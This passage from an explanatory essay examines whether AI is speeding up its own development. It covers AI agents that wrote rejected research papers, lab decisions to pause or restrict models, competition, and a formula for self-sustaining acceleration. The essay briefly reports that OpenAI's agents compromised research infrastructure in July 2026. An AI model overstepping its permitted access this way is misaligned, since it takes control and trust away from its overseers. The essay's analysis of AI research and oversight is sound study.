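They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on data shifts discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called a "proof by example" fallacy.

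The agents seem to have had less trouble getting a roughly accurate assessment of their work than acting on it, whereas Mahoney expected a parent to have trouble recognising a better child. Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished text. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts favourably.

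The AI reviewer may still be a bad judge of research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether it can tell good work from bad, researchers would also have to give it good papers. If it can, a laboratory could use it to select among many attempts or to train better agents.

Two questions are also a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they couldn't test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had limited.

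### Deciding which model to keep

OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. After its agents compromised research infrastructure in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that the model might have cyber capabilities that the company classes as critical.

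Astra faced this restriction because it might be dangerously capable in one respect. If a parent simply kept its highest-scoring child, there would have been no reason to restrict Astra.

In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the restriction. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Holding back one candidate therefore gave other models more resources, and total training hardly slowed.

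### Customers, investors and rivals

Staff choose which models to offer, but they don't control which ones people use. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 and OpenAI's had 1,481 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on competing models (Stanford HAI, 2026). By Elo's formula, Anthropic's should win only about 53 of every 100 votes between them. When models are this close, companies compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields, so a model can lose customers to a rival that is no more intelligent.

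Customers also help pay for the next model. When a model earns more, its maker can afford more chips and data, which make its successor more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says this is self-evidently happening already, but notes that laboratories still finance most of their spending from outside investment. An investor who expects a company to do well can keep its lineage going for years before customers pay enough to support it. The environment thus has some influence over which lineages continue, even though staff make every choice within them.

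Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to reject a candidate model. Anthropic argues that one laboratory pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front. The company says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Rules that applied to everyone would make it easier for a company to shelve a dangerous model, because its rivals couldn't simply release one like it.

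### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could greatly speed up its own development without ever choosing a successor. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs. Even then, a fixed number of people could still choose every model.

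In their main calculation, acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, b is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and c is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product abc is below 1, progress from this feedback alone gradually slows.

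Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past trends that a is about 1 and c is about 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch index. The product then exceeds 1 if b is more than about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. To reach this threshold, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

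The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate was right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

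This calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. In a note published by METR, two of the researchers say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Such an acceleration might be confined to work that is easy to check. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only the one that has a quick test. If AI cuts the computing for that process to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further improvements to it cannot bring the total below 50 unless AI or someone else also improves the process that is hard to test.
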